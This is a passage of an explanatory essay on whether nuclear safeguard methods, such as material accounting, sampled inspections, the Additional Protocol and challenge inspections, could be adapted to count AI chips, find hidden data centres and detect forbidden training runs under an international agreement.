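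Nvidia's latest results suggest this group may be growing. Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, up 71% from a year before. Specialist AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. The hyperscalers' share of these sales fell from about 69% to 56% over the year, though it rose slightly from the previous quarter.

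That doesn't prove that their share of all compute is falling, because Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Still, anyone who relies on the 71% figure should recheck it every year.

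Knowing who owns the chips also helps a regulator less than it seems to. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented almost all their chips, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers, and outside investors own part of some data centres that people associate with a single AI company. Nuclear law makes one licensed operator responsible for each plant, whoever financed it. A chip rule could do the same, but data centres, unlike reactors, can have tenants, so the rule would also have to make the operator keep track of them.

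All five of the large owners are American, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. An American regulator could therefore reach most of the world's stock through ordinary domestic law. But an international agreement that exempted the leading AI power from inspection, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the nuclear-weapon states, would leave out most of the chips.

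## Can chips be counted as nuclear material is counted?

A register of chip owners would cost little compared with the chips, but governments could rely on it only if inspectors could check its entries against the physical chips. The IAEA faces the same problem with uranium and plutonium. Its main tool is material balance accounting, which compares records with measurements.

### Balancing the books

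A state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas. An area may be a whole reactor or one part of a plant, but its boundary must be where the operator can measure everything that crosses it. The operator records each receipt and shipment, and also changes inside the area, such as plutonium forming in a reactor. Updating the last count with these changes gives the book inventory, the amount that should be there. About once a year at most sites, the operator measures the material present, the physical inventory, and IAEA inspectors check the result with their own measurements.

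The gap between the two inventories is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, an American reference page, gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the closing stock. Suppose an area opens with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should then hold 120 kilograms. If the operator finds 117, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

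Whether 3 kilograms of material unaccounted for (MUF) is a concern depends on the material's form. Reactor fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count it. The IAEA calls a site that handles only intact objects an item facility. Its MUF should be zero, and any other figure means a mistake in the records or a missing object. A bulk facility handles gas, powder or liquid. Some of this clings to pipes or ends up in waste, and the operator weighs and samples the rest. Each measurement has an error, so a bulk facility almost never reports a MUF of exactly zero, even when no material has been diverted. Sometimes the figure is negative, as if the facility had gained material.

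### The dispute over large reprocessing plants

The IAEA's expected errors date from the 1970s and reflect what operators had achieved in practice: 0.2% at an enrichment plant, 0.3% at a uranium fuel factory and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

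The 1% is a standard deviation, so chance alone would put the yearly figure off by more than 80 kilograms in about one year in three. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a theft and only a 5% chance each year of accusing an honest plant, the theft must be at least about 3.3 standard deviations, which is more than 260 kilograms a year, or about 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, made this argument in 1990, and other critics have since concluded that the IAEA can't meet its own detection goal at large reprocessing plants.

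Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors also use cameras, seals and instruments in the tanks, and can close the balance far more often than once a year, a method called near-real-time accountancy. In one month Rokkasho would separate about 670 kilograms, and 1% of that is under 7 kilograms, less than one significant quantity. This works well against a sudden theft but less well against someone who takes a little every month, because a scale that reads slightly wrong does so every month, and the errors add up.

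Accounting discrepancies added up even at Japan's much smaller plant at Tokai. In 2003 Japan reported that the plant's books and measurements differed by 206 kilograms after 25 years, out of roughly 7 tonnes of plutonium. Officials reduced the gap to 59 kilograms after recalculating how much had gone into waste or decayed. Nobody has produced evidence of diversion, but the accounts alone couldn't rule it out.

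The practical record is better than the arithmetic suggests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under the comprehensive safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. Baker relied on published sources, which would not include an attempt that nobody noticed. Safeguards have also had few hard tests, since Japan is now the only state without nuclear weapons that has a large reprocessing plant.

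### North Korea's 90 grams

Every material balance starts from an opening stock, which a state declares when it joins the system. In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990, from damaged fuel rods used in its Yongbyon reactor.

IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing building and sent the samples to laboratories. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium traces in the waste also didn't match the plutonium North Korea had shown the inspectors. North Korea had almost certainly separated more than it declared, but the inspectors couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

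American satellite images then pointed to two places where North Korea might be hiding waste that could have settled the question. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June, but withdrew a decade later.

Baker argues that compulsory declarations help even when states lie, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For example, if North Korea had declared only "a small amount", the dates obtained from the samples would not have contradicted it. But the inspectors caught the lie by analysing the chemistry of the material. Accounting alone would not have exposed it, because the declared figures balanced.

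### Three hundred chips out of 100,000

Chips are discrete items with serial numbers, and nobody can divert a few grams of one, so counting them avoids the measurement errors that trouble Rokkasho. For accounting purposes, a chip is like a reactor fuel assembly, the easy case in nuclear safeguards. American and Soviet inspectors also used serial numbers to track missiles.

Inspectors wouldn't need to read every number. The IAEA has a standard formula for how many items to check:

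n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of missing items inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of missing all d. If inspectors choose n chips at random, any particular missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the formula is an approximation. It is close when the sample is a small part of the stock.

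Take a company that declares 100,000 chips, and suppose that 1,000 of them are gone. With β at 5%, n comes to 299. A simple check gives the same answer: each chip drawn has a 99% chance of being present, and 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is about 0.05. So about 300 checks give a 95% chance of drawing at least one missing chip. The sample grows quickly if inspectors care about smaller losses:

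| Chips declared | Missing chips to detect | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2,950 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 25,900 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 6,000 |

Nuclear inspectors usually work in the part of this range that requires many checks. In a store of 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, four cans make a significant quantity, and the formula requires inspectors to check 527 of the 1,000. Chip inspectors could check a much smaller share of the stock if they only needed to detect the loss of thousands of chips, which depends on how much compute is dangerous. In that case, about 6,000 checks would be enough for a stock of 20 million chips, Epoch AI's worldwide count. Baker considered a far larger stock, 2.5 billion chips, and found that inspectors would have to examine only 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of finding a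 serious violation. He estimates that the IAEA examines roughly 140,000 items a year in its inventories and checks another 25,000 seals.

Checking 300 chips and finding them all doesn't prove that the other 99,700 are there. If only 100 were missing, 300 checks would catch the loss about a quarter of the time. Twelve monthly rounds, each with a fresh sample, would raise the chance to 97%, provided the chips stayed missing.

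Inspectors could seal chips in storage, and perhaps whole racks. The IAEA already does something like this with reactors that run for 18 months between refuellings. Its inspectors leave the sealed core alone at the yearly check and count the fuel when the operator next opens it. But data centre operators open servers for repairs far more often than every 18 months.

### Missing, mended or faked

In practice, an inspector who looks for a missing chip will not always know that it is missing, and not every missing chip is suspicious. The formula does not account for either possibility.

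When chips fail, technicians replace them with chips that have different serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That is only about five chips, so the rate is uncertain. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If its records ran a month behind, about 38 entries would be wrong at any time, and roughly one audit in nine would turn up a chip missing for an innocent reason. Inspectors would have to follow up each case, as the IAEA does when an item facility has a MUF above zero.

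Scrapping is easier to abuse, because an owner can falsely report that it has melted down a chip and then sell it. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete. He also proposes a rule, borrowed from the IAEA, that sites hold chips for a minimum time before sending them on, so that an owner cannot claim that any chip the inspectors ask for has just left the building.

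Resale is harder to follow. Some buyers get their chips from Nvidia or a server maker, while others go through a distributor and then one of many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under American law, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. The resellers are liable, even abroad, but American officials may need a foreign government's help to see their records.

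A chip can also be replaced by a fake. An indictment that American prosecutors unsealed in March 2026 alleges a scheme of this kind. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which the defendants had secretly sent on to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, they allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas before a visit by US Commerce Department inspectors.

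Random sampling does not expose a replica that inspectors mistake for a real chip. If they recognise only half of the fakes, the 95% chance in the example above falls to about 78%. Chips give off no radiation to measure, so an inspector has to switch one on to check it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and confirm a chip's identity using the secret key its maker built into it.

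Avellar and Grunewald also propose that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had moved the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time. The two say the checks would add only a small fraction to the replacements data centres already make. That is true of a large pool, where 6,000 requests spread over 20 million chips would add about 7%. But if a single owner of 100,000 chips had to send in 300, its replacements would rise by two-thirds. Foreign owners may also hesitate to reinstall a chip that American officials have held for several days.

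### Secrets in the server room

Competitors would value knowing how many chips a company owns, and inspectors walking through a data centre might see much more. Baker expects owners to object that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. He points out that governments accepted comparable risks in the nuclear case. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy sites are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear missiles.

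IAEA rules also let a state ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the process in between. Inspectors could treat a server hall the same way, counting chips at the door and asking staff to bring out any they wanted to examine. This would protect a cloud company's customers fairly well during a count, but it would not show what the chips had been computing, which is a separate and harder problem.

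### Who would keep the register?

An inspector needs a list of chips to sample from, and nobody has a complete one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, has licence applications and shipping records. Avellar and Grunewald note that these show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it has now. Ordinary exporters don't have to give BIS inventory logs, but a group of foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep such logs and report twice a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that export controls depend on officials being able to check who has a chip after its sale, but provide no way to check.

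Several researchers have proposed chip registers to fill the gap. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield suggests a register under which the last recorded owner would be responsible for a missing chip, much as the Atomic Energy Commission charged companies for fuel they lost. Each company would then have a reason to check its buyers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central database that would record every chip's serial number, owners, transfers and declared use, starting at the factory. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a register would be useful against developers who spread training over many small sites to avoid notice, since they would need large numbers of smuggled or secretly made chips.

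Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run the register and use it for their random return requests. They also want it to cover resales between foreign countries, but doubt that every government would cooperate. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, is mainly about chips that report their own location, but it would also let the commerce secretary collect data from exporters, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The central register was still only a proposal when Avellar and Grunewald published their paper in September.

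A register started now would have the same problem that inspectors faced in North Korea in 1992. Millions of chips are already in use, officials would have to rely on owners to declare them, and a chip contains no americium that could be used to date its history. But older chips' share of total computing power should shrink quickly. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, chips sold after the register began would provide about half of the total after nine months and seven-eighths after 27 months, even if nobody retired an old chip. Governments could therefore require registration at the factory first and register older chips when owners resell them or send them for repair.

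## Could inspectors find chips that nobody declared?

Inspectors can use a register to discover that a declared chip is missing, but not to find a chip that nobody declared. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem until 1991, when they discovered how close Iraq had come to building a bomb while its declared uranium stayed where it was supposed to be.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted its comprehensive safeguards. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites and found the declared material there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb at secret facilities, some in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other governments learned how far the work had progressed only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers than usual.

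Iraq planned to divert uranium from a safeguarded reactor only after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Accounting might have caught the diversion, but Iraq dropped the plan when coalition bombs happened to destroy equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

Comprehensive safeguards were never designed to find secret plants. According to experts Baker cites, negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would spot and report such plants, and that most states couldn't build a complete fuel cycle alone. They also thought that states would refuse to let inspectors go anywhere they liked, and that the IAEA had no good way to search anyway. The assumption about intelligence agencies failed in Iraq. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement, and routine inspections didn't reveal them.

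### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA first turned to powers it had but wasn't using, such as asking for the designs of new plants earlier and taking environmental samples. Its members then negotiated the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines and mills, the other buildings on a nuclear site, closed plants, workshops that make centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. If inspectors find something on this list that the state left out, the omission is strong evidence, because states rarely have a peaceful reason to hide such things.

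Inspectors can visit the declared places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to visit any other location in the country, but at first they can only take environmental samples there, the same kind of surface wipes that exposed North Korea's false declaration. They can look around and use radiation detectors only if the results leave the question open. This method has worked in Iran, where inspectors sampled three suspected sites, at least some of which other governments had told them about. They found particles of processed uranium at all three, and Iran struggled to explain them.

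The Protocol doesn't let inspectors force their way in. A state that says it can't provide access to an undeclared location must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring place or by other means. If the IAEA still can't verify that the state is complying, it can report this to the Security Council without proving that any material was diverted. Baker describes the principle as guilty until verified innocent, but adds that in practice the agency makes such reports only when the evidence is fairly clear.

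Other governments decide what happens next. The Non-Proliferation Treaty names no penalties, and the IAEA's own are weak. It can cut off technical help, ask for supplied material back and suspend a state's membership rights. States can also avoid the Protocol. When Baker wrote, over half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons had adopted it, but many hadn't, and Iran had applied it for some years and then stopped. North Korea could refuse today much as it did in 1993. A refusal does give inspectors an early warning that something may be wrong.

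Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret uranium or plutonium plant while the Protocol applied to it. That could mean that the Protocol deters cheating, that states planning to cheat don't sign it, or that a state cheated and nobody noticed.

### From uranium particles to cooling towers

Uranium particles can stay on a wall after the machines have gone, but computing leaves no similar trace for inspectors to swipe, so the 24 hours' notice is a bigger problem with chips. A server holding eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so a cluster of 10,000 chips weighs roughly 160 tonnes, and a dozen or so lorries could carry it away. With enough staff, an owner might empty the building before inspectors arrived. They would then find far more power and cooling than an ordinary warehouse needs, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that the building held chips.

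Satellite images could help inspectors find undeclared data centres, and the IAEA already uses them to check what states report and to plan inspections. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so analysts can look for cooling equipment that is larger than a building of that size would normally need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, mostly at companies that weren't trying to hide them. A government could search much more thoroughly, but it would also face owners who were trying to hide their chips.

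Electricity records offer another clue, because most commercial buildings use less power at night while a data centre's demand hardly changes. But smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and the United States alone has 137 known mining sites. A state that wanted to hide a data centre could also withhold the records or avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. It notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a government could probably build a covert supply.

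Trade records have exposed contradictions in nuclear cases. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that can block radiation, and said it was for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The buyer stopped the deliveries after Israeli bombs destroyed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

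This kind of evidence should be stronger for chips, because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable limit, since a state can mine its own uranium and build its own centrifuges. A million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but they are very unlikely to have a single owner. The limit also depends on accurate production figures. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could run a secret factory for advanced AI chips today, but a state with its own chip industry could under-report what its known factories make.

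Nuclear inspectors have depended most on intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries, and its own routine procedures didn't lead it to the hidden sites in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely led it there, though the Syrian tip came only after Israel had bombed the reactor. In Iraq, the IAEA had special powers from the Security Council.

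An inspectorate for chips would probably need such tips just as much, and governments share them only when they want to. The United States has some of the best intelligence agencies and most of the world's AI compute, and it would have little reason to report an undeclared site of its own. Whistleblowers could partly make up for this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests paying them, as the American financial regulator does when it gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. A state might stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so the paper also proposes regular in-person interviews.

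A tip needs a neutral check, because the government that supplies it can forge documents or misread an image. In a challenge inspection, inspectors make that check by visiting a site that the accused state never declared. This is the easiest of the nuclear methods to copy, since inspectors who get into a room full of AI servers can see what they are, but it is hard to get them in on time.

### Baker's design

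Baker combined these methods into the most complete early design for checking a country's AI chips. He offers it as evidence that nuclear methods could produce a reliable system, and says it isn't a policy proposal.

The design assumes a treaty under which states declare all cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, and keep data-centre chips in declared buildings except when moving them from one to another. It also assumes that cheating takes many chips. Baker's calculations use 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and he notes that it must not be possible to get around the rules with ordinary consumer chips.

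Inspectors would first try to stop chips from reaching a secret site. Instruments on the chip-making machines would record how much a factory produced, and inspectors would compare this with its purchases of materials. They would search the factory for undeclared machines, watch its gates and use cameras to follow chips in transit. They would also look for chips that got through. They would use satellites and purchases of data-centre equipment to identify suspect buildings, which they could then visit. In declared data centres, they would search for extra servers and secret rooms, and watch the exits in case somebody moved chips during the search.

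Baker counts at least five layers of defence against the use of many chips at undeclared sites, and three against tampering with declared chips. He tentatively judges the system highly reliable, partly because similar methods have worked well in nuclear arms control.

The design is weaker than its number of layers suggests. The nuclear record is mostly about declared material, and Baker himself describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons work. Monitoring factory gates is also much easier for missiles than for chips. The United States and the Soviet Union each stationed 30 monitors outside the other's missile assembly plants, but they only had to check objects big enough to hold a banned missile, and an AI chip fits in a coat pocket. Even for missiles, the New START treaty of 2010 left out this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not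 very useful. Factory controls also don't cover the millions of chips already in use, so inspectors would have to search for any that owners didn't declare.

A year later, Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods, sorted by whether they need nothing from the suspected state, permission to enter, or special features in the chips. They expect no single method to be foolproof, but say that in combination one method can cover the gaps in another. They also list ways to evade each method, some of which defeat several at once. For example, an underground data centre beside a power station would be hard to see from above and would draw power where high demand would not look unusual.

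*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones. It proposes six layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and inspectors can attach a device only to a chip they know about. The proposal uses satellite images only as a supplement. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people are the readiest to use, but they can't say how effective these would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

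### How small could a hidden site be?

Koopmanschap and Barten give the clearest estimates. They divide the work of enforcing an AI agreement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from escaping and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as sites get smaller, and found that it had received less attention than monitoring in eight proposed systems. Their estimates depend mainly on how a site gets rid of its heat:

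| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling | Can a search find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like a hospital's or hotel's | Much harder |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign; it fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, so a row of them on a building this small stands out. The cooling for a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of many other buildings, and inspectors would have many more buildings to check.

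The boundary of 10,000 comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The boundary could be lower, because four is a tiny number and intelligence agencies may have better tools. It could also be higher, because the results apply only to data centres that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with active concealment, inspectors couldn't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

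A concealed site could be underground, inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, or on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that a state is less likely to choose the seabed than an underground or disguised building, and that a seabed site would be easiest to detect during construction.

Whether a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips matters depends on the rule it breaks. Four of the eight proposals cap the size of a training run, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach the highest cap but only 28 hours to reach the lowest. A single container of 100 H100s could reach the lowest in under four months. Searching for hidden sites could therefore help enforce a high cap, but enforcing a cap of 10^24 would depend almost entirely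 on keeping track of the chips themselves.

Treaties can also make the search easier. Some agreements between Washington and Moscow banned each side from interfering with the other's satellite surveillance, for example by putting nets over mobile missiles. An AI treaty could ban underground data centres or require data centres to keep their cooling equipment visible from above. Concealment would then itself be a violation, so inspectors who found a buried data centre wouldn't need to show what it had computed.

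### How much certainty is enough?

Governments have argued before about a small chance of missing a hidden violation. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments, not expert calculations, about how much doubt a government could accept and, especially on the Soviet side, how much spying. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

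Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same argument over AI. In his example, the United States and China agree to declare all training runs above a certain size, and must then decide how large a secret run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly. He fears a cycle in which a state worried about spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more access. Test-ban opponents did something similar when they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but they assumed it would be easier to use than it probably was.

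The cycle should be weakest for satellites, which need no permission, and strongest for challenge inspections, because the building inspectors most want to enter may be a legitimate military data centre. Daley suggests that the two sides agree in advance which ways of cheating to test for, and have outside experts repeat the tests. This would at least stop the same technical dispute from restarting at every negotiation.

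In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) warn against designing verification around the worst case. Both come from nuclear policy, and they say people working on AI often confuse IAEA inspections of civil programmes with arms-control treaties, under which rivals check each other's weapons. They argue that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology in both.

The IAEA's record supports the view that an inspection system can work without certainty. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities, and the number had been similar before the pandemic. Governments haven't treated those 60 states as if they were secretly building bombs.

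Whether governments would be as patient about AI depends on what they think a hidden cluster could do. A government that expects a small secret lead to become permanent will find it hard to ignore the worst case, however unlikely inspectors say it is. Daley accepts this and limits his proposal to a world in which neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent.

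## Can anyone tell a forbidden use from a permitted one?

An inspector who gets into a data centre still has to work out whether its chips are doing anything forbidden. It is easier than it seems to tell what a working chip is doing, and the line between reactor fuel and bombs is not as clear as it looks. Both points weaken the common objection that the nuclear comparison fails here because fuel and bombs are plainly different, while a chip does the same arithmetic for a hospital and an army.

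### How the nuclear line came about

American officials saw early on that plants built to make reactor fuel could be a cover for making bomb material. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) quotes one official who wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate foreign nuclear plants on their own, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

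The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans all nuclear explosive devices, not only weapons. While it was being negotiated, some governments hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosions, but a device that can do that could also serve as a bomb. The treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and sets no limit on enrichment. Its ban doesn't cover non-explosive military uses, so IAEA rules let a state withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine.

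Governments have also disagreed about what counts as "peaceful". In 1974 India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Canada rejected that description. Iran maintains that the treaty gives it a right to enrich uranium, and American governments have mostly denied that it does. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed enrichment but temporarily limited it to 3.67% uranium-235.

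In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, uses this history to dispute the claim that nuclear technology has hard lines and AI has none. She writes that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where the line was. The line emerged from political, legal and technical negotiation, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which weren't always the most reliable.

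Once governments have agreed on an enrichment limit, inspectors can easily check it. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector beside a pipe can measure the enrichment of the gas inside. The IAEA installed such detectors at Iran's Natanz plant in 2016. In early 2023, when Iran was openly enriching to 60%, inspectors found particles enriched to nearly 84% at another plant, and Iran blamed an accidental fluctuation. The measurement showed how far the plant had enriched uranium, but not why. Isotopes give similar clues about plutonium, because an operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium removes fuel from the reactor after months instead of years.

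No instrument can measure a chip's purpose, so an inspector has to judge it from what the chip is doing and where.

### Two scales

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe have a theory about why states manage to control some technologies with civilian uses and fail with others. They rate each technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them and owners deploy them differently, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its price.

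Inspectors need to see more when military use is hard to distinguish from other uses, but if the technology is widespread, that extra access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to a deal: long-range missiles since 1970 | Close inspection needed but tolerable: nuclear technology |
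| **Many uses** | Intelligence or limited inspections are enough: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone", where deals fail: cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed position over time. By their own grading, 23 of the 29 cases strongly support the theory.

Enrichment for peaceful purposes is hard to distinguish from enrichment for weapons, but enrichment has few uses, which helps explain why states let inspectors in. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns about the state's ability to build a bomb and very little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear companies. It didn't raise any wider military worry, and its officials saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany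 had no bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Their cases leave out components such as microprocessors, so placing AI chips there is an inference, but the chips score badly on both scales. The same chip can plan deliveries for a retailer or an army, in the same kind of building, and its owner can switch between the two by loading another program. AI chips are also highly integrated because they have many uses, although the high price of the best ones makes them slightly less so.

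The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, one of Vaynman and Volpe's cases, is more encouraging. It includes intrusive inspections, even though chemicals are used throughout the economy and a chemical weapons plant can look like an ordinary one. Vaynman and Volpe point out that chemical weapons had only a small role in most armies, so inspections exposed few other military secrets, and that companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. Inspections of data centres would expose few military secrets only as long as armed forces make little use of the centres.

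The theory is about limits on military use, but a government can also limit something that an inspector can recognise without knowing its purpose. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, inspectors check where the plutonium is instead of judging the government's intentions. A cap on large training runs would work the same way. An inspector would need to tell training from other computation, which is much easier than telling an army's computation from a retailer's.

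### What an inspector could measure

The number of chips and the time they ran limit how much computation they could have done. A thousand H100s at full speed for 30 days can perform about 2.6×10^24 operations, so an inspector who trusts the count and the dates knows that they didn't train a model the size of Grok 4, which took about 190 times as many operations. The limit doesn't show what the chips were used for, and an owner can get around it by pausing a run, saving the weights and continuing in another building.

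A data centre's electricity use gives a closer estimate. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting it into a rough number of operations, but they caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

The pattern of power use distinguishes training from inference better than the total does. In training, the network repeatedly computes an output (the forward pass), computes how each weight should change (the backward pass), and updates the weights. Inference uses only forward passes. In a large training run the chips go through this cycle together, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that tracks this rhythm through a meter outside the chips, even as the rhythm drifts and smaller jobs run in the background. The paper's power readings come from a mathematical model first used to study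 the stability of electricity grids, so they can't show how well the detector would work in a real building.

Traffic between chips is another sign of whether they are training a model or running one for customers. Chips in a training run exchange results across the whole cluster in every cycle, while a chip answering customers' questions mostly communicates with the few others that hold the same copy of the model.

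Wasil and colleagues would add document checks and possibly reviews of code at the developer's offices. They think a visit to the data centre would probably reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of what they had done.

### Shavit's scheme

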